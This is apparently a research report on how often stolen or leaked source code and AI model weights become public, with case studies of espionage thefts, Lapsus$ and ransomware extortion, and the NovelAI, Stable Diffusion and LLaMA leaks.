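Most of the evidence about thefts by governments comes from such statements. In mid-December 2009, Google detected an attack from China in which the intruders stole intellectual property. At least twenty other large companies were targets, according to Google's *A new approach to China* (2010). Google didn't say what the intruders had taken. A person with direct knowledge of the investigation told The New York Times that they stole Gaia, the program that controlled logins to almost all of Google's web services. The attack took less than two days, according to the version of the story carried by NDTV.

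That account comes from one unnamed person, so it is weaker evidence than a company statement. But 17 years later, no public copy of Gaia is known.

In 2020, hackers whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a back door in an update to SolarWinds' network management software. Microsoft was among the many organisations that installed the update. It found that the intruders had used some of its internal accounts to view source code. They had also downloaded code from a small number of repositories, Help Net Security reported when the investigation ended in February 2021.

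The code was for small parts of the cloud service Azure, the email server Exchange, and Intune, which companies use to manage their staff's devices. The intruders were looking for secrets such as passwords and keys, but Microsoft said the code contained none, according to Redmondmag's *Solorigate Attackers Saw Microsoft Code* (2021).

In January 2021 an anonymous website offered what it called partial Windows source code for $600,000, supposedly from this campaign. The sellers never showed that they had it, and many researchers suspected a fraud. None of the code that Microsoft described is known to have come out since. The same Russian group got into some of Microsoft's source code again in early 2024, again without any known publication. (The Microsoft code that the extortion group Lapsus$ posted in 2022 came from a separate theft.)

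F5 makes BIG-IP, a family of devices and software that large organisations place at the edge of their networks to direct traffic and control access. The company discovered an intrusion in August 2025 and announced it on 15 October, after the US Department of Justice agreed in September that it should wait. The intruders had taken part of the BIG-IP source code and F5's information about flaws it had not yet disclosed. F5 told the US securities regulator that some of the stolen files described how a small percentage of customers had set up their equipment.

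F5 blamed a state but did not name it. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026), later reports linked the intruders to China and said they had been in the network for at least a year. A week after the announcement, F5's security chief wrote in *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) that the company had not seen any of the stolen material in public or on the dark web. No public copy is known to have appeared since.

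| Material | Taken | Published | Who took or released it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 and 2000 | Unknown | February 2004 | Unknown; copy came from Mainsoft | Published in part; theft or leak from gated access |
| Cisco router software | By May 2004 | May 2004 | A Swedish teenager, according to US prosecutors | Published in part |
| Symantec's pcAnywhere | 2006 | February 2012 | Thief unknown; YamaTough's group posted it | Published after failed extortion |
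| Google's Gaia | December 2009 | No known publication | Intruders from China | No known use |
| Opera's Presto | Unknown | February 2016 | Unknown | Published |
| Windows Shared Source Kit | Unknown | By June 2017 | Probably an authorised recipient | Leak from gated access |
| Apple's iBoot | 2016 | By February 2018 | An Apple employee, then friends | Published |
| Windows XP and Server 2003 | Unknown | September 2020 | Unknown | Published |
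| Azure, Exchange and Intune | 2020 | No known publication | Russian intelligence, according to the US | No known use |
| Twitch | By October 2021 | October 2021 | Unknown | Published |
| Yandex | Probably February 2022 | January 2023 | An employee, according to a former manager | Published |
| F5's BIG-IP | By August 2025 | No known publication | A state, probably China | No confirmed use |

### Why a spy keeps stolen code private

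Spies want such code mainly because it helps them find flaws that the owner doesn't know about. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the owner has released a fix, so even customers who install every update are exposed.

After the F5 theft, the US cybersecurity agency CISA described how an attacker could look for such flaws, in an order quoted in FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025). The attacker could examine the code without running it (static analysis), for example to find a place where the program fails to check the length of a message, or run the program and watch how it reacts to unusual input (dynamic analysis). The attacker can then write an exploit, which is software that uses the flaw to get into a customer's network.

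An intelligence agency that steals source code to find exploitable flaws would make those flaws less useful by publishing the code. Independent researchers would read it and report flaws, which the owner would then fix. Rival spies and criminals would find some of the same flaws and use them carelessly, which would alert defenders. Publication could also reveal a theft that the owner had not noticed. The agency would gain little in return, since it doesn't need a ransom or a reputation on a forum.

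One objection to this reasoning is Apple's claim that its security doesn't depend on secret code. Microsoft said much the same about its products after the SolarWinds intrusion. Skilled researchers find serious flaws in BIG-IP and Windows without the source code by reverse-engineering the compiled product, which any customer can obtain. For such products, the source code saves an attacker time but is not essential. It should help more with an online service like Gaia, because outsiders don't even have the compiled version. Well-designed software also withstands inspection better, but Symantec's advice to switch off pcAnywhere shows that a company can't always count on this.

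*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) didn't identify a zero-day that had come from stolen code, but it described a campaign in which Chinese espionage groups used a back door called Brickstorm to go after technology companies' intellectual property, potentially including source code. The intruders could use it to discover new flaws and attack the companies' customers, according to the report. Google's threat analysts attributed at least 10 of the 90 zero-days they counted in 2025 to Chinese espionage groups. In an earlier report on Brickstorm, Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the intruders went undetected for 393 days on average, which would leave plenty of time to study what they took.

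The F5 case comes closest to demonstrating that attackers use stolen data to exploit flaws. In October 2025, F5 released a fix for a flaw that it believed could only crash BIG-IP systems. In March 2026, it learned that attackers were using the flaw to run their own programs on customers' systems, which is far more serious. Beazley Security (2026) concluded that the attackers appeared to have used the data stolen from F5.

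That is plausible, but neither F5 nor CISA has confirmed it. Once F5 had released its patch, any capable attacker could have found the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. F5 could not say when the attacks began, so it is unclear whether they started before the patch. The intruders had also taken F5's notes on undisclosed flaws, which may have helped them more than the code.

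In September 2026, attackers exploited another serious BIG-IP flaw before F5 had a fix, according to The Hacker News' *F5 Patches Critical BIG-IP APM Zero-Day Exploited for Unauthenticated RCE* (2026). Neither F5 nor CISA identified the attackers in the public records of the flaw. Attackers were exploiting zero-days in network equipment long before this theft, so the new attack is only weak evidence that someone is searching the stolen code for flaws.

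Stolen code can remain private even when several teams have it. Charrier and colleagues think that Chinese espionage groups increasingly share exploits with each other, and the groups might share source code too. The iBoot case suggests that each additional group would make an accidental leak more likely, although intelligence services are presumably better than jailbreakers at keeping secrets.

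## Lapsus$ and the ransomware gangs that threaten to publish

Unlike a spy, who benefits from keeping a theft secret, an extortionist has to tell the victim. The extortionist copies a company's files and threatens to post them unless the company pays. Once the files are public, the company no longer has a reason to pay. A thief who wants money therefore has reason to publish mainly when a victim refuses, so that the next victim takes the threat seriously.

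The most that a company should pay for silence depends on what it believes about the thief:

most worth paying = cost of publication × (chance of publication after refusing − chance of publication after paying)

Suppose publication would cost a company $10 million, and the company expects a 60% chance of publication if it refuses to pay and a 10% chance if it pays. Paying is then worth up to $5 million. If the company thinks the gang is unreliable and expects a 40% chance of publication even after paying, paying is worth only up to $2 million. A gang therefore has to persuade its victims that it will publish if they refuse and won't publish if they pay.

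A thief with no reputation to protect has less reason to carry out a threat to publish. The people who stole Cyberpunk 2077's code from CD Projekt, for example, put it up for auction after the company refused to negotiate.

### Lapsus$ in 2021 and early 2022

Lapsus$ was a loose group of hackers, mostly in Britain and Brazil, that stole source code and announced many of its thefts on the messaging app Telegram. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) gives the group 8 to 10 known members in April 2022. Some were teenagers. The group bought stolen passwords, tricked employees and offered insiders money for access.

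Money was only part of Lapsus$'s motive. The Board found that the group demanded payments but rarely followed up. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2022) obtained a week of the group's private chats, in which the group's 17-year-old leader, known as White, showed far more interest in stealing and leaking source code than in being paid. The FBI told the Board that it had found no evidence that anyone had paid Lapsus$ a ransom and did not know of the group selling stolen data, but other experts thought that some victims had paid.

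In one of its earliest code thefts, Lapsus$ attacked the British telecoms company BT and its mobile network EE in 2021 and demanded $4 million over customer data and source code. The details came out only at a trial. BT did not pay, according to Information Age's *Teenagers charged over hacking spree*, and the code is not known to have become public.

In February 2022 Lapsus$ broke into the chip designer Nvidia's network and claimed to have taken a terabyte of data. It demanded that Nvidia remove a limit on how fast its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency. Nvidia refused. The group then released about 20 gigabytes, which it called "part one", and on 1 March it also demanded that Nvidia make its graphics drivers open source, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Employee Data Leaked, Hackers Threaten Trade Secrets*.

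The released files were mostly source code, including that of DLSS, Nvidia's software for improving game graphics. TechPowerUp reported that the archive was 18.8 gigabytes compressed and 75 gigabytes unpacked, while the Board says about 150 gigabytes were released from an unnamed company that is clearly Nvidia. Even the highest figure is only 15% of what Lapsus$ claimed to have. Lapsus$ also said that Nvidia had connected to one of the group's machines and encrypted the stolen data, but that the group had kept a backup.

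In early March, Lapsus$ posted about 190 gigabytes of Samsung's source code and other internal data. Samsung confirmed the theft on 7 March.

On 22 March Lapsus$ began releasing 37 gigabytes of Microsoft source code from more than 250 projects. The group had boasted on Telegram about its access to Microsoft while it was still downloading, which helped Microsoft interrupt the download. It was copying projects in alphabetical order, so it got code for Azure, Bing and Cortana but little from later in the alphabet.

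That week it also posted screenshots from inside Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses. The Board says intruders reached Okta tools that contained source code and customer data, but it doesn't report that they copied any code.

Globant, a software consultancy, acknowledged a breach on 30 March after Lapsus$ published 70 gigabytes of its data. The hackers had got in with a stolen access token that was five years old. The files included source code that belonged to Globant's customers.

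### The code that Lapsus$ lost

On 19 March 2022 Lapsus$ got into T-Mobile's tool for managing customer accounts. Some members wanted to use it to take over rich people's phone numbers and rob them, but another, White, cut the connection and went after source code. His script copied 38,588 repositories, the folders that hold a project's code and its history, in about 12 hours, according to HotHardware's *LAPSUS$ Hackers Stole T-Mobile Source Code But The FBI Schooled Them*.

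Lapsus$ members feared police raids, so they kept stolen files on a rented Amazon server instead of their own computers. The FBI seized the server, and the members had no backup. They broke back into T-Mobile and tried to copy everything again, but the company's systems revoked their access. No public copy of T-Mobile's code is known, and the seizure may well have prevented one.

T-Mobile said it had "no evidence that the intruder was able to obtain anything of value", according to The Record's *T-Mobile confirms Lapsus$ breach, says no customer or government info accessed*. That statement is hard to reconcile with White's screenshot of the finished download.

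The chats also showed that White had stolen many gigabytes of code from SASCAR, a Brazilian company that tracks lorries. Lapsus$ had defaced SASCAR's website but does not seem to have published the code. KrebsOnSecurity concluded that the group stole much more source code than it boasted about.

### Uber and Grand Theft Auto

White was Arion Kurtaj, from Oxford. In September 2022, while on bail for earlier offences, he hacked the financial company Revolut, then Uber two days later, and then Rockstar Games, the maker of Grand Theft Auto (GTA). Insurance Journal (2023) reported from his trial that the Uber attack caused nearly $3 million of damage. The Board describes a victim, almost certainly Uber, from which the attacker downloaded internal messages and possibly invoice data and reports about security flaws. There is no sign that he took Uber's source code.

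Police had confiscated Kurtaj's laptop, so he attacked Rockstar with a phone, a hotel television and an Amazon Firestick streaming device. He wrote to Rockstar's staff that if the company didn't contact him within 24 hours, "I will start releasing the source code", according to AOL's *British teenager behind GTA 6 hack receives indefinite hospital order*. He posted 90 clips of the unfinished GTA VI and some source code files on a fan forum. He also offered to sell the source code of an older game, GTA V, for at least $10,000.

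Accounts differ on how much code became public in 2022. The Board lists the source code of two flagship games as stolen and published, but it cites only the hacker's own forum post. GAMINGbible's *GTA 5 source code almost certainly stolen* (2022) reported evidence only for the theft of GTA V's code. The 2022 release is therefore better recorded as partial.

Kurtaj had given the GTA V source code to someone else, and part of it leaked in November 2022, as Parreno (2022) reported in *Part Of GTA 5’s Source Code Has Leaked*. The code then circulated privately for another year, according to Taylor-Hill in *GTA 5 Source Code, GTA 6 Code, and Bully 2 Files Leaked*.

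On 24 December 2023 someone posted links to what seemed to be the full GTA V source code on Telegram, Discord and the dark web. The poster thanked Kurtaj, whom a judge had ordered three days earlier to be held indefinitely in a secure hospital. The leaker, speaking to a group of malware researchers, said they had received the code in August 2023 and wanted to stop fraudsters who were taking money from GTA V hobbyists by pretending to have it.

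Rockstar did not comment at the time, and SiliconANGLE's *GTA V source code allegedly leaked* (2023) could not authenticate the files. But Abrams, a reporter at the security site BleepingComputer, looked at them and thought they were legitimate. If so, the full code became public 15 months after a threat to release it within a day, while the thief was locked up.

Rockstar has since suffered a separate breach. In April 2026 the extortion group ShinyHunters began posting data it said came from the company. The data included the source code of anti-cheat software, according to ThaiCERT's *ShinyHunters Claims Breach of Rockstar Games, Releases Over 8.1GB of Internal Data* (2026).

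| Victim | Taken | Published | Date of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT and EE | Customer data and source code | Nothing known | |
| Nvidia | 1 terabyte, according to Lapsus$ | About 20 GB compressed | By 1 March 2022 |
| Samsung | At least 190 GB | About 190 GB | Early March 2022 |
| Microsoft | At least 37 GB | 37 GB | From 22 March 2022 |
| Okta | No confirmed theft of code | Screenshots | March 2022 |
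| Globant | At least 70 GB | 70 GB | By 30 March 2022 |
| T-Mobile | 38,588 repositories | Nothing known | |
| SASCAR | Many gigabytes of source code | Nothing known | |
| Uber | Internal messages and possibly other records | No known source code | |
| Rockstar | GTA V code and GTA VI clips | Clips and some code, then apparently all of GTA V | September 2022 to December 2023 |

### Two publication shares from one group

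Eight of these ten victims lost source code, and code from five of those eight (63%) became public: Nvidia, Samsung, Microsoft, Globant and Rockstar.

Counting only the thefts Lapsus$ announced would give a higher figure, because most of the code it boasted about became public. The private chats revealed the T-Mobile and SASCAR thefts, and a prosecution revealed the BT case. If Lapsus$ stole code from other companies and never mentioned it, the true share is lower than 63%.

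The share of stolen data that was published can be calculated by volume for only four companies, because usable figures for how much was taken exist only for them. Lapsus$ claimed to have taken 1,000 gigabytes from Nvidia, and it took at least 190 from Samsung, 37 from Microsoft and 70 from Globant, for a total of 1,297. If 20 gigabytes of Nvidia's data and all of the other three companies' data became public, 317 gigabytes were published, or 24% of the total. The share by victim is 100%, because all four companies had at least some data published.

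The two shares differ mainly because of Nvidia. It counts as one victim in four, but it accounts for 77% of the data, and Lapsus$ released only about a fiftieth of what it said it had taken. The volume share also moves a great deal with small changes in the assumptions:

| Assumption | Published (GB) | Taken (GB) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies, 20 GB released from Nvidia | 317 | 1,297 | 24% |
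| The same, but 150 GB released from Nvidia | 447 | 1,297 | 34% |
| First row plus T-Mobile, at an invented 10 MB per repository | 317 | 1,683 | 19% |
| First row plus Electronic Arts | 1,097 | 2,077 | 53% |

The last row includes Electronic Arts because KrebsOnSecurity linked White to the theft of 780 gigabytes from the company in 2021, before Lapsus$ used its name widely. Including this case more than doubles the share.

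The share by victim is a better guide to whether a secret gets out than the share by volume. The share by volume depends on the group's own claim about how much it took from Nvidia, and no outsider knows how much it took from the other three companies beyond what it posted. Volume is also a poor measure of importance. The Nvidia release included two small certificates used to verify the origin of software, and criminals later used them to make malware look legitimate.

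### How many victims pay

Ransomware gangs have attacked far more companies than Lapsus$ did, and most want money more than attention. They often encrypt a victim's files as well as copy them, so a victim may pay to restore its systems. Figures for theft without encryption are the closest match for stolen source code, because the owner usually still has the original.

Coveware, a firm that helps victims respond to extortion, reports every quarter what share of its clients paid. Among clients whose data was copied but not encrypted, 15% paid in the second quarter of 2026, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). That was a record low. TechRadar's *The end of ransomware* reported that 19% of such clients paid in the third quarter of 2025, compared with 23% of clients across all kinds of attack.

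These rates may be based on very few companies. Coveware doesn't give its number of cases, but its percentages by industry and by company size all fit a total of 99. If half of those cases involved theft alone, 15% would mean that seven or eight companies paid. That would be consistent with a true payment rate from about 8% to 27%, so the fall from 19% to 15% could be chance.

Coveware's clients also don't represent all victims. Companies that ignore the demand have little need for a negotiator, and leaving them out makes the payment rate look too high. Companies that want to pay quickly and quietly may not hire one either, which makes the rate look too low.

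Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey by a security company, found that 48% of victims whose data was encrypted had paid. Coveware's rates are much lower, but the two aren't directly comparable because Sophos' percentage leaves out attacks that didn't encrypt anything. Attackers encrypted data in 56% of attacks, so victims paid after encryption in about 27% of all attacks (56% × 48%). The smallest organisations in Sophos' comparison by size had 100 to 250 staff, so the results may not hold for smaller ones. The results also depend on companies admitting that they paid.

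### From a leak site to a download

Most gangs run a leak site, a page on the dark web where they name victims and post stolen files. LockBit, the most prolific, supplied software and a leak site to other criminals, called affiliates, who carried out the attacks. By February 2024 it had listed more than 2,000 victims who refused to pay, according to The Record's *Police plan week of LockBit revelations after capturing ‘unprecedented’ intelligence*.

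Police took over LockBit's systems in February 2024, which gave them a rare view of cases that never reached the group's leak site. LockBit's affiliates had built more than 7,000 attacks since June 2022, and at least 2,110 victims had entered into some negotiation, according to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*.

These figures don't give a reliable estimate of how often attacks lead to a listing. Dividing 2,000 listed victims by 7,000 attacks gives 29%, but the 2,000 is a running total for the leak site, while the 7,000 covers only 20 months. Affiliates also build attacks that they may never launch. Of 194 affiliates, 148 built attacks but only 119 negotiated with a victim.

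A listing is also weak evidence of a theft. LockBit set up a new site after the police operation and padded it with old victims and with attacks that used other gangs' software. A gang that names a company may also never release the company's files.

In October 2025 a group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters listed 39 companies whose customer records it said it had stolen from their accounts with the software company Salesforce, and set a deadline of 10 October. It published data from only six of them (15%) and said that it "can't" leak any more, according to Expert Insights' *Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters Begin Leaking Stolen Salesforce Data*. The group also claimed that some victims had paid and asked to stay on the list as cover. Nobody has confirmed this, and the group had an obvious reason to pretend that its threats worked.

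Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, later found that someone appeared to have defaced the leak site. The outcome may therefore reflect this disruption more than the group's choices. Six releases from one campaign also can't establish a general rate.

The payment rate and the release rate fit together as follows:

publication share = (share who refuse × share of refusers whose data comes out) + (share who pay × share of payers whose data comes out anyway)

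If 15% of victims pay, and gangs publish the data of all the others but none of those who paid, then 85% of victims have their data published. If gangs release files as rarely as the Hunters did, the share is about 15%. The payment figures don't show what gangs do after a victim refuses to pay, so they can't be used to narrow this range.

### The data that LockBit kept

A victim who pays for deletion can't check whether the gang has kept a copy. The National Crime Agency, which led the operation against LockBit, found that the gang "did not routinely delete stolen data" after victims paid.

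The affiliates who negotiated with victims may not have known this, so some of them may have promised deletion sincerely. Police raised the subject again in a message to affiliates in October 2024, and according to the headline of *Did LockBit really delete your data if you paid them* (2024), even the affiliates were unaware.

LockBit also misled the public about its own rules. After an affiliate attacked a children's hospital in December 2022, the gang apologised and said it had expelled the attacker. Police found that the affiliate stayed, built 127 attacks and received several ransoms.

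According to Coveware, many lawyers and incident responders advised victims before the seizure that paying LockBit was fairly safe. They reasoned that a gang that depends on payments would protect its reputation, and few paying victims had had their data published. They may have been right about publication, since the police accuse LockBit in their announcement of keeping the data, not of posting it. But the victims were paying for deletion, and any copy the gang keeps can become public years later if the gang breaks up, quarrels or loses control of it.

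Paying one group to delete stolen data doesn't stop another group that already has a copy, as a case in June 2026 showed. A group called Icarus stole customer records from Klue, a software company, along with sales messages and prices belonging to many of its clients. Someone reportedly paid for the data to be deleted. A separate criminal group then turned out to have samples of the data and the names of the victims, who faced further extortion.

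Such cases make victims less willing to pay, because they now think their data is more likely to be published even if they do. Coveware thinks this is one reason the payment rate is falling. It is hard to predict how the gangs will respond. They could publish more often to put more pressure on victims to pay, or they could return to encrypting files. SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Groups May Pivot Back to Encryption as Data Theft Tactics Falter* reports that Coveware expects a return to encryption.

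### Customer records as a stand-in for source code

Ransomware statistics mostly cover records about customers and staff. Software services was the most common industry in Coveware's latest cases, at 17%, but Coveware doesn't separate stolen code from stolen customer lists.

The refusal rate probably carries over to source code fairly well, because a software company faces the same unverifiable promise. BT, Nvidia, CD Projekt, Electronic Arts and Riot Games all refused. (Companies that paid would have had good reason to keep quiet, so this list is not a fair sample.)

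Payment also depends on who would suffer from publication. In the second quarter of 2026, a group called Silent Ransom got several very large payments from law firms, which helped push the average payment in Coveware's data to $1.9 million, while the median was $150,000. A law firm's files contain its clients' secrets, and it could lose those clients if the files were published. Publishing stolen source code mostly hurts its owner, who can often keep selling the product.

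The comparison between source code and customer records is weaker for what happens after a victim refuses to pay. Thieves who can't get a ransom have more reason to keep personal details, which they can use for fraud, than code like FIFA 21's, which is hard to sell. Fans also repost leaked game code, while few people want an airline's customer list. Both differences suggest that thieves publish source code more often than customer records after a refusal, at least if the product is famous.

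The two groups' results agree with this. Lapsus$ or its associates published code from five of eight victims, while the Hunters published records from six of 39. But White enjoyed leaking code for its own sake, so part of the gap probably comes from the thieves' motives rather than from what they stole.

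## The theft of NovelAI's image models in 2022

In October 2022 an intruder took the code and trained weights of NovelAI Diffusion, an AI image generator. Within about a day, anyone with an ordinary gaming computer could download and run it. Unlike the ransomware gangs, the intruder made no publicly known demand for money.

### A popular model for subscribers only

NovelAI is an online service from Anlatan, an American company. It started in 2021 as a tool for writing stories with AI and added an image generator on 3 October 2022. Users type a description and get a picture, usually in the style of Japanese animation.

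Anlatan had not built the model from nothing. It fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose weights the British company Stability AI had released that August, on pictures from Danbooru, a site where volunteers label anime art with very detailed tags. NovelAI later described its main changes in a technical post:

- Stable Diffusion had learned from square pictures with the edges cut off, so its people often lacked heads or feet. NovelAI grouped its training pictures by shape, and usually had to cut off fewer than 32 pixels.
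- Users could write descriptions three times as long, up to 225 tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 75.
- The model took its reading of the description from an earlier stage of the text-processing network. This helped it keep details apart, so that a request for a character in a red dress was less likely to produce red hair as well.

In NovelAI's launch thread on Reddit, one user called the image generator's results "insanely better" than those of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Nieman Lab reported that a spike in use forced the company to pause the service for emergency maintenance. It also reported that many Japanese artists were angry about how well the service imitated anime styles.

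Only paying subscribers could use the generator, with prices starting at $10. A user in the launch thread asked for a version to run at home. Another replied that this wouldn't suit the company's business, because people would pass the model on. A third thought it "very slimy" to train on free art and volunteers' tags and then restrict access to the result. The thread shows that some fans wanted a free copy and thought they had a moral claim to one, but there is no sign that any of these users took part in the theft.

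### The breach of 6 October

The intruder broke in three days after the launch. An anonymous user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face (stopleakedmodel, 2023) wrote that someone had gained unauthorised access to NovelAI's GitHub account and "secondary" repositories. The post is weak evidence because it is anonymous, but it agrees with the company's announcement at the time, which acknowledged that proprietary software and source code had leaked. Nobody has publicly identified the intruder or explained how they got in.

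Links to a torrent of the files soon appeared on 4chan. People who download a torrent also send pieces of it to each other, so it keeps working as long as somebody shares a complete copy, and no single company can delete it. The files included the anime image models, the code that ran them, and small add-on networks called hypernetworks, which change a model's style. A second torrent reportedly followed within days, but its contents are less well documented.

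The best evidence of what the thief took is the owner's takedown notice to GitHub, dated 30 November. In it, Anlatan (2022) complained that a user was distributing "our model and development code" and had also copied its back-end software, called hydra, from a private repository. Anlatan swore under penalty of perjury that the notice was accurate, so there is little doubt that the files were real.

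The gap between theft and publication was much shorter than the 13 days for Half-Life 2. As in that case, someone other than the thief may have posted the files.

### Running the stolen model at home

The model was small. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has roughly a billion weights, which take up about 4 gigabytes at four bytes each and would fit on a DVD. Storing each weight in two bytes, at lower precision, halves the size. A language model with a trillion weights would take up about 2,000 gigabytes even at the lower precision.

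It also ran on cheap hardware. The hobbyist guide *The definitive Stable Diffusion experience* lists the minimum as an Nvidia graphics card with 2 gigabytes of memory, from a generation first sold in 2014. Many people who played computer games already had a better card.

These people also had the software. Since August, hobbyists had been running Stable Diffusion at home with a free program by a developer known as AUTOMATIC1111. The program could load the stolen file much like any other version of Stable Diffusion because Anlatan had kept the basic layout. Users had to change a setting called "CLIP skip" to match the way NovelAI processed descriptions. They could check their settings with the "Hello Asuka" test, generating a picture of a well-known anime character and comparing it with the one the paid service produced from the same instructions.

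AUTOMATIC1111 added support for hypernetworks almost immediately after the leak. Stability AI accused the developer of using stolen code and banned them from its Discord server. The developer denied copying the code, and people continued to download the program after the ban.

Anlatan published its technical post only days after the theft. Other developers could therefore learn the main methods legally, without opening the stolen files.

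### Merges and forgotten recipes

Hobbyists soon used the stolen weights as an ingredient in new models. Some fine-tuned them on more pictures. Others made merges, which combine two models by averaging each weight in one with the corresponding weight in the other:

merged weight = *a* × weight in model A + (1 − *a*) × weight in model B

If *a* is 0.3, the result is 30% model A and 70% model B. Merging takes minutes on a home computer and needs no training, but it works only if the two models have the same layout and are related closely enough. The stolen model met both conditions for most of the anime models hobbyists were making, since nearly all of them came from Stable Diffusion.

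Repeated merging dilutes a model's contribution without removing it. Suppose someone merges the NovelAI model half and half with another model, and three more people in turn merge the result half and half with a different model. The last model is still about 6% NovelAI (½ × ½ × ½ × ½), and its maker may never have seen the stolen file.

Anything V3, a popular anime model from late 2022, was widely thought to contain the NovelAI weights. One hobbyist who built on it advertised a version with "most of the NAI removed", listed two of the other ingredients only as question marks, and apologised for not keeping proper track.

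In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Was the leaked NAI model, or a merge containing it, the base*, a user who wanted to avoid the stolen weights asked a model maker whether their model contained them. The maker said that the leaked model was not the base but could have come in through a merge, and added, "I forgot which models I merged it with." The maker planned to start again from a clean model but was putting it off because of the expense.

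Record-keeping has not improved much since. *modelDNA* (2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parentage. It also presents a way to work out a merged model's recipe from its weights, by sampling a small part of each file and finding the proportions of the suspected parents that best reproduce the merged model. The method worked on merges whose recipes were already public.

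The same arithmetic should apply to the old anime models, although later fine-tuning would make the proportions less exact. Such a test would be much better evidence than the accusations that followed the leak. For example, the anonymous account githubLEAKnovelai claimed that OrangeMixs, a popular family of merges, contained the stolen model. The claim may be true, but it did not come from Anlatan.

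### The takedown notices

Anlatan used copyright law to get copies removed. On 12 November 2022 it sent Google at least two notices saying that people were distributing the leaked weights through Colab notebooks, which are documents that let people run programs on Google's computers. The text of these notices is in a Hugging Face thread, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い* ("suspected copyright infringement"), where an anonymous user presented them as proof that Anything V3 was illegal. Other users called this spam, and the quoted notices do not mention Anything V3.

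The notice to GitHub at the end of November shows how hard it was to get copies taken down. Anlatan had caught the same user once before, and the notice listed 23 copies that other people had made of the user's project. Most of the copies had "NovelAI" in their names, but the original was by then called "ImageAI", so the user had probably renamed it to attract less attention.

GitHub published the notice and gave at least some project owners a chance to make changes before disabling anything. Such removals discouraged companies from using the model openly but had no effect on the torrents.

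*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a later study of other image models, suggests that deleting a model from one site does little to make it unavailable. It examined a 4chan community that makes fake nude pictures of real people. Nearly all of the models on a site that the community used had first appeared on Hugging Face or the similar site Civitai. Of these, 63% had been removed from their original site at least once, but all of those could still be downloaded elsewhere. These were models that somebody had saved, so the share of all deleted models that remain available is probably lower.

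### NovelAI's business after the leak

Anlatan survived the theft. In March 2023 it was among the first customers to get Nvidia's new H100 chips from the cloud company CoreWeave, and it has kept releasing new image models. It is unclear how many subscribers it lost to the free copies, or how much faster it might have grown without them.

Two users in the launch thread had disagreed about whether a company could survive giving its model away. One thought it could, because most people have neither the skill nor the hardware to run a model at home and would rather pay for a website. The other was more doubtful but suggested that frequent updates could make piracy too much trouble. NovelAI's later history is consistent with both ideas.

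The second version of the anime model, released in 2023, made pictures with about 2.6 times as many pixels as the first. The third, released that November, used a larger base model from Stability AI and took about 75,000 H100 hours to train. *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, a guide to the third version written by users, includes the questions "Will this model leak?" and "Is local dead???", which suggests that the paid service had become much better than what people could run at home. None of NovelAI's later models is known to have leaked.

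NovelAI stopped relying on public base models with its fourth version. The copy stolen in 2022 is no substitute for the current fifth version, which took 268,000 hours of computing on B200 chips to train, according to NovelAI's *Image Generation Models*. Those chips are newer and faster than the H100.

Anlatan eventually released the stolen model itself, posting the files of NovelAI's *nai-anime-v1-full* on Hugging Face on 20 August 2024, more than 22 months after the theft. NovelAI called it "our oldest anime model" and offered it for research and personal use, under a licence that forbids commercial use. It has since released the weights of its other first-generation models and of the second version. By then it no longer offered any of these models to subscribers, so it risked little by releasing them.

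Without the theft, nobody but Anlatan could have run the model for at least the first year, when the company was still selling access to it. Keeping the model secret would therefore have had some value, even though it was later officially released.

### The early leaks of Stable Diffusion and SDXL 0.9

Stable Diffusion itself had leaked two months before the NovelAI theft. AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* records that the weights reportedly appeared on 4chan before the release date, and dates the incident to 17 August 2022. Stability AI had already given copies to researchers, one of whom probably leaked them. The company had always intended to publish the weights, and did so on 22 August.

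Much the same happened in July 2023 with SDXL 0.9, a test version of Stability AI's next model. The company offered the weights to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to share them. Copies soon circulated as torrents, and the finished model, SDXL 1.0, came out on 26 July.

| Model | Leaked | How the weights got out | Official release | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | By 17 August 2022 | Probably a recipient with gated access | 22 August 2022 | At least 5 days |
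| NovelAI's first anime model | October 2022 | Theft | 20 August 2024 | Over 22 months |
| SDXL 0.9 | Early July 2023 | Probably a recipient with gated access | 26 July 2023, as SDXL 1.0 | About 3 weeks |

Only the NovelAI case belongs in the publication share, because the other two were probably not thefts. Those two cases are also poor evidence about how well a developer can keep a model secret, because Stability AI gave copies to many outsiders and had no strong reason to guard weights it was about to release publicly. A recipient who leaked them could also expect little punishment.

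The early leaks also did less damage than the NovelAI theft, at least to the developer. According to the AI Incident Database, 4chan users made pornographic fakes of celebrities with Stable Diffusion. This seriously harmed the people depicted, but the official release would have given the same users the same model a few days later.

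## Language models leaked by people who had been given access

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. On 24 February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced a language model called LLaMA and offered its weights to researchers who applied for them. Meta had announced no plan to let everyone download the model, but someone posted the weights on 4chan about a week later. Stable Diffusion had leaked in much the same way the summer before, when Stability AI was about to publish it anyway.

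### LLaMA

Meta restricted access to LLaMA because of criticism of Galactica, a model trained on scientific texts that it had released for anyone to use in November 2022. Galactica cited research papers that did not exist, including some on the benefits of eating crushed glass, and Meta shut it down after three days of criticism. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) describes how this led the company to require applications for LLaMA and to withhold a commercial licence. Meta (2023) said it would decide case by case whether to give access to academics, industry laboratories and people in government or civil society.

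Meta released LLaMA to 4,000 outside researchers, according to The New York Times (2023). It seems to have vetted applicants lightly. One successful applicant wrote in an online forum thread, *LLaMA leak and whistleblowing in pre-AGI era*, that they entered "None" in the required field for previous publications and received the weights very quickly.

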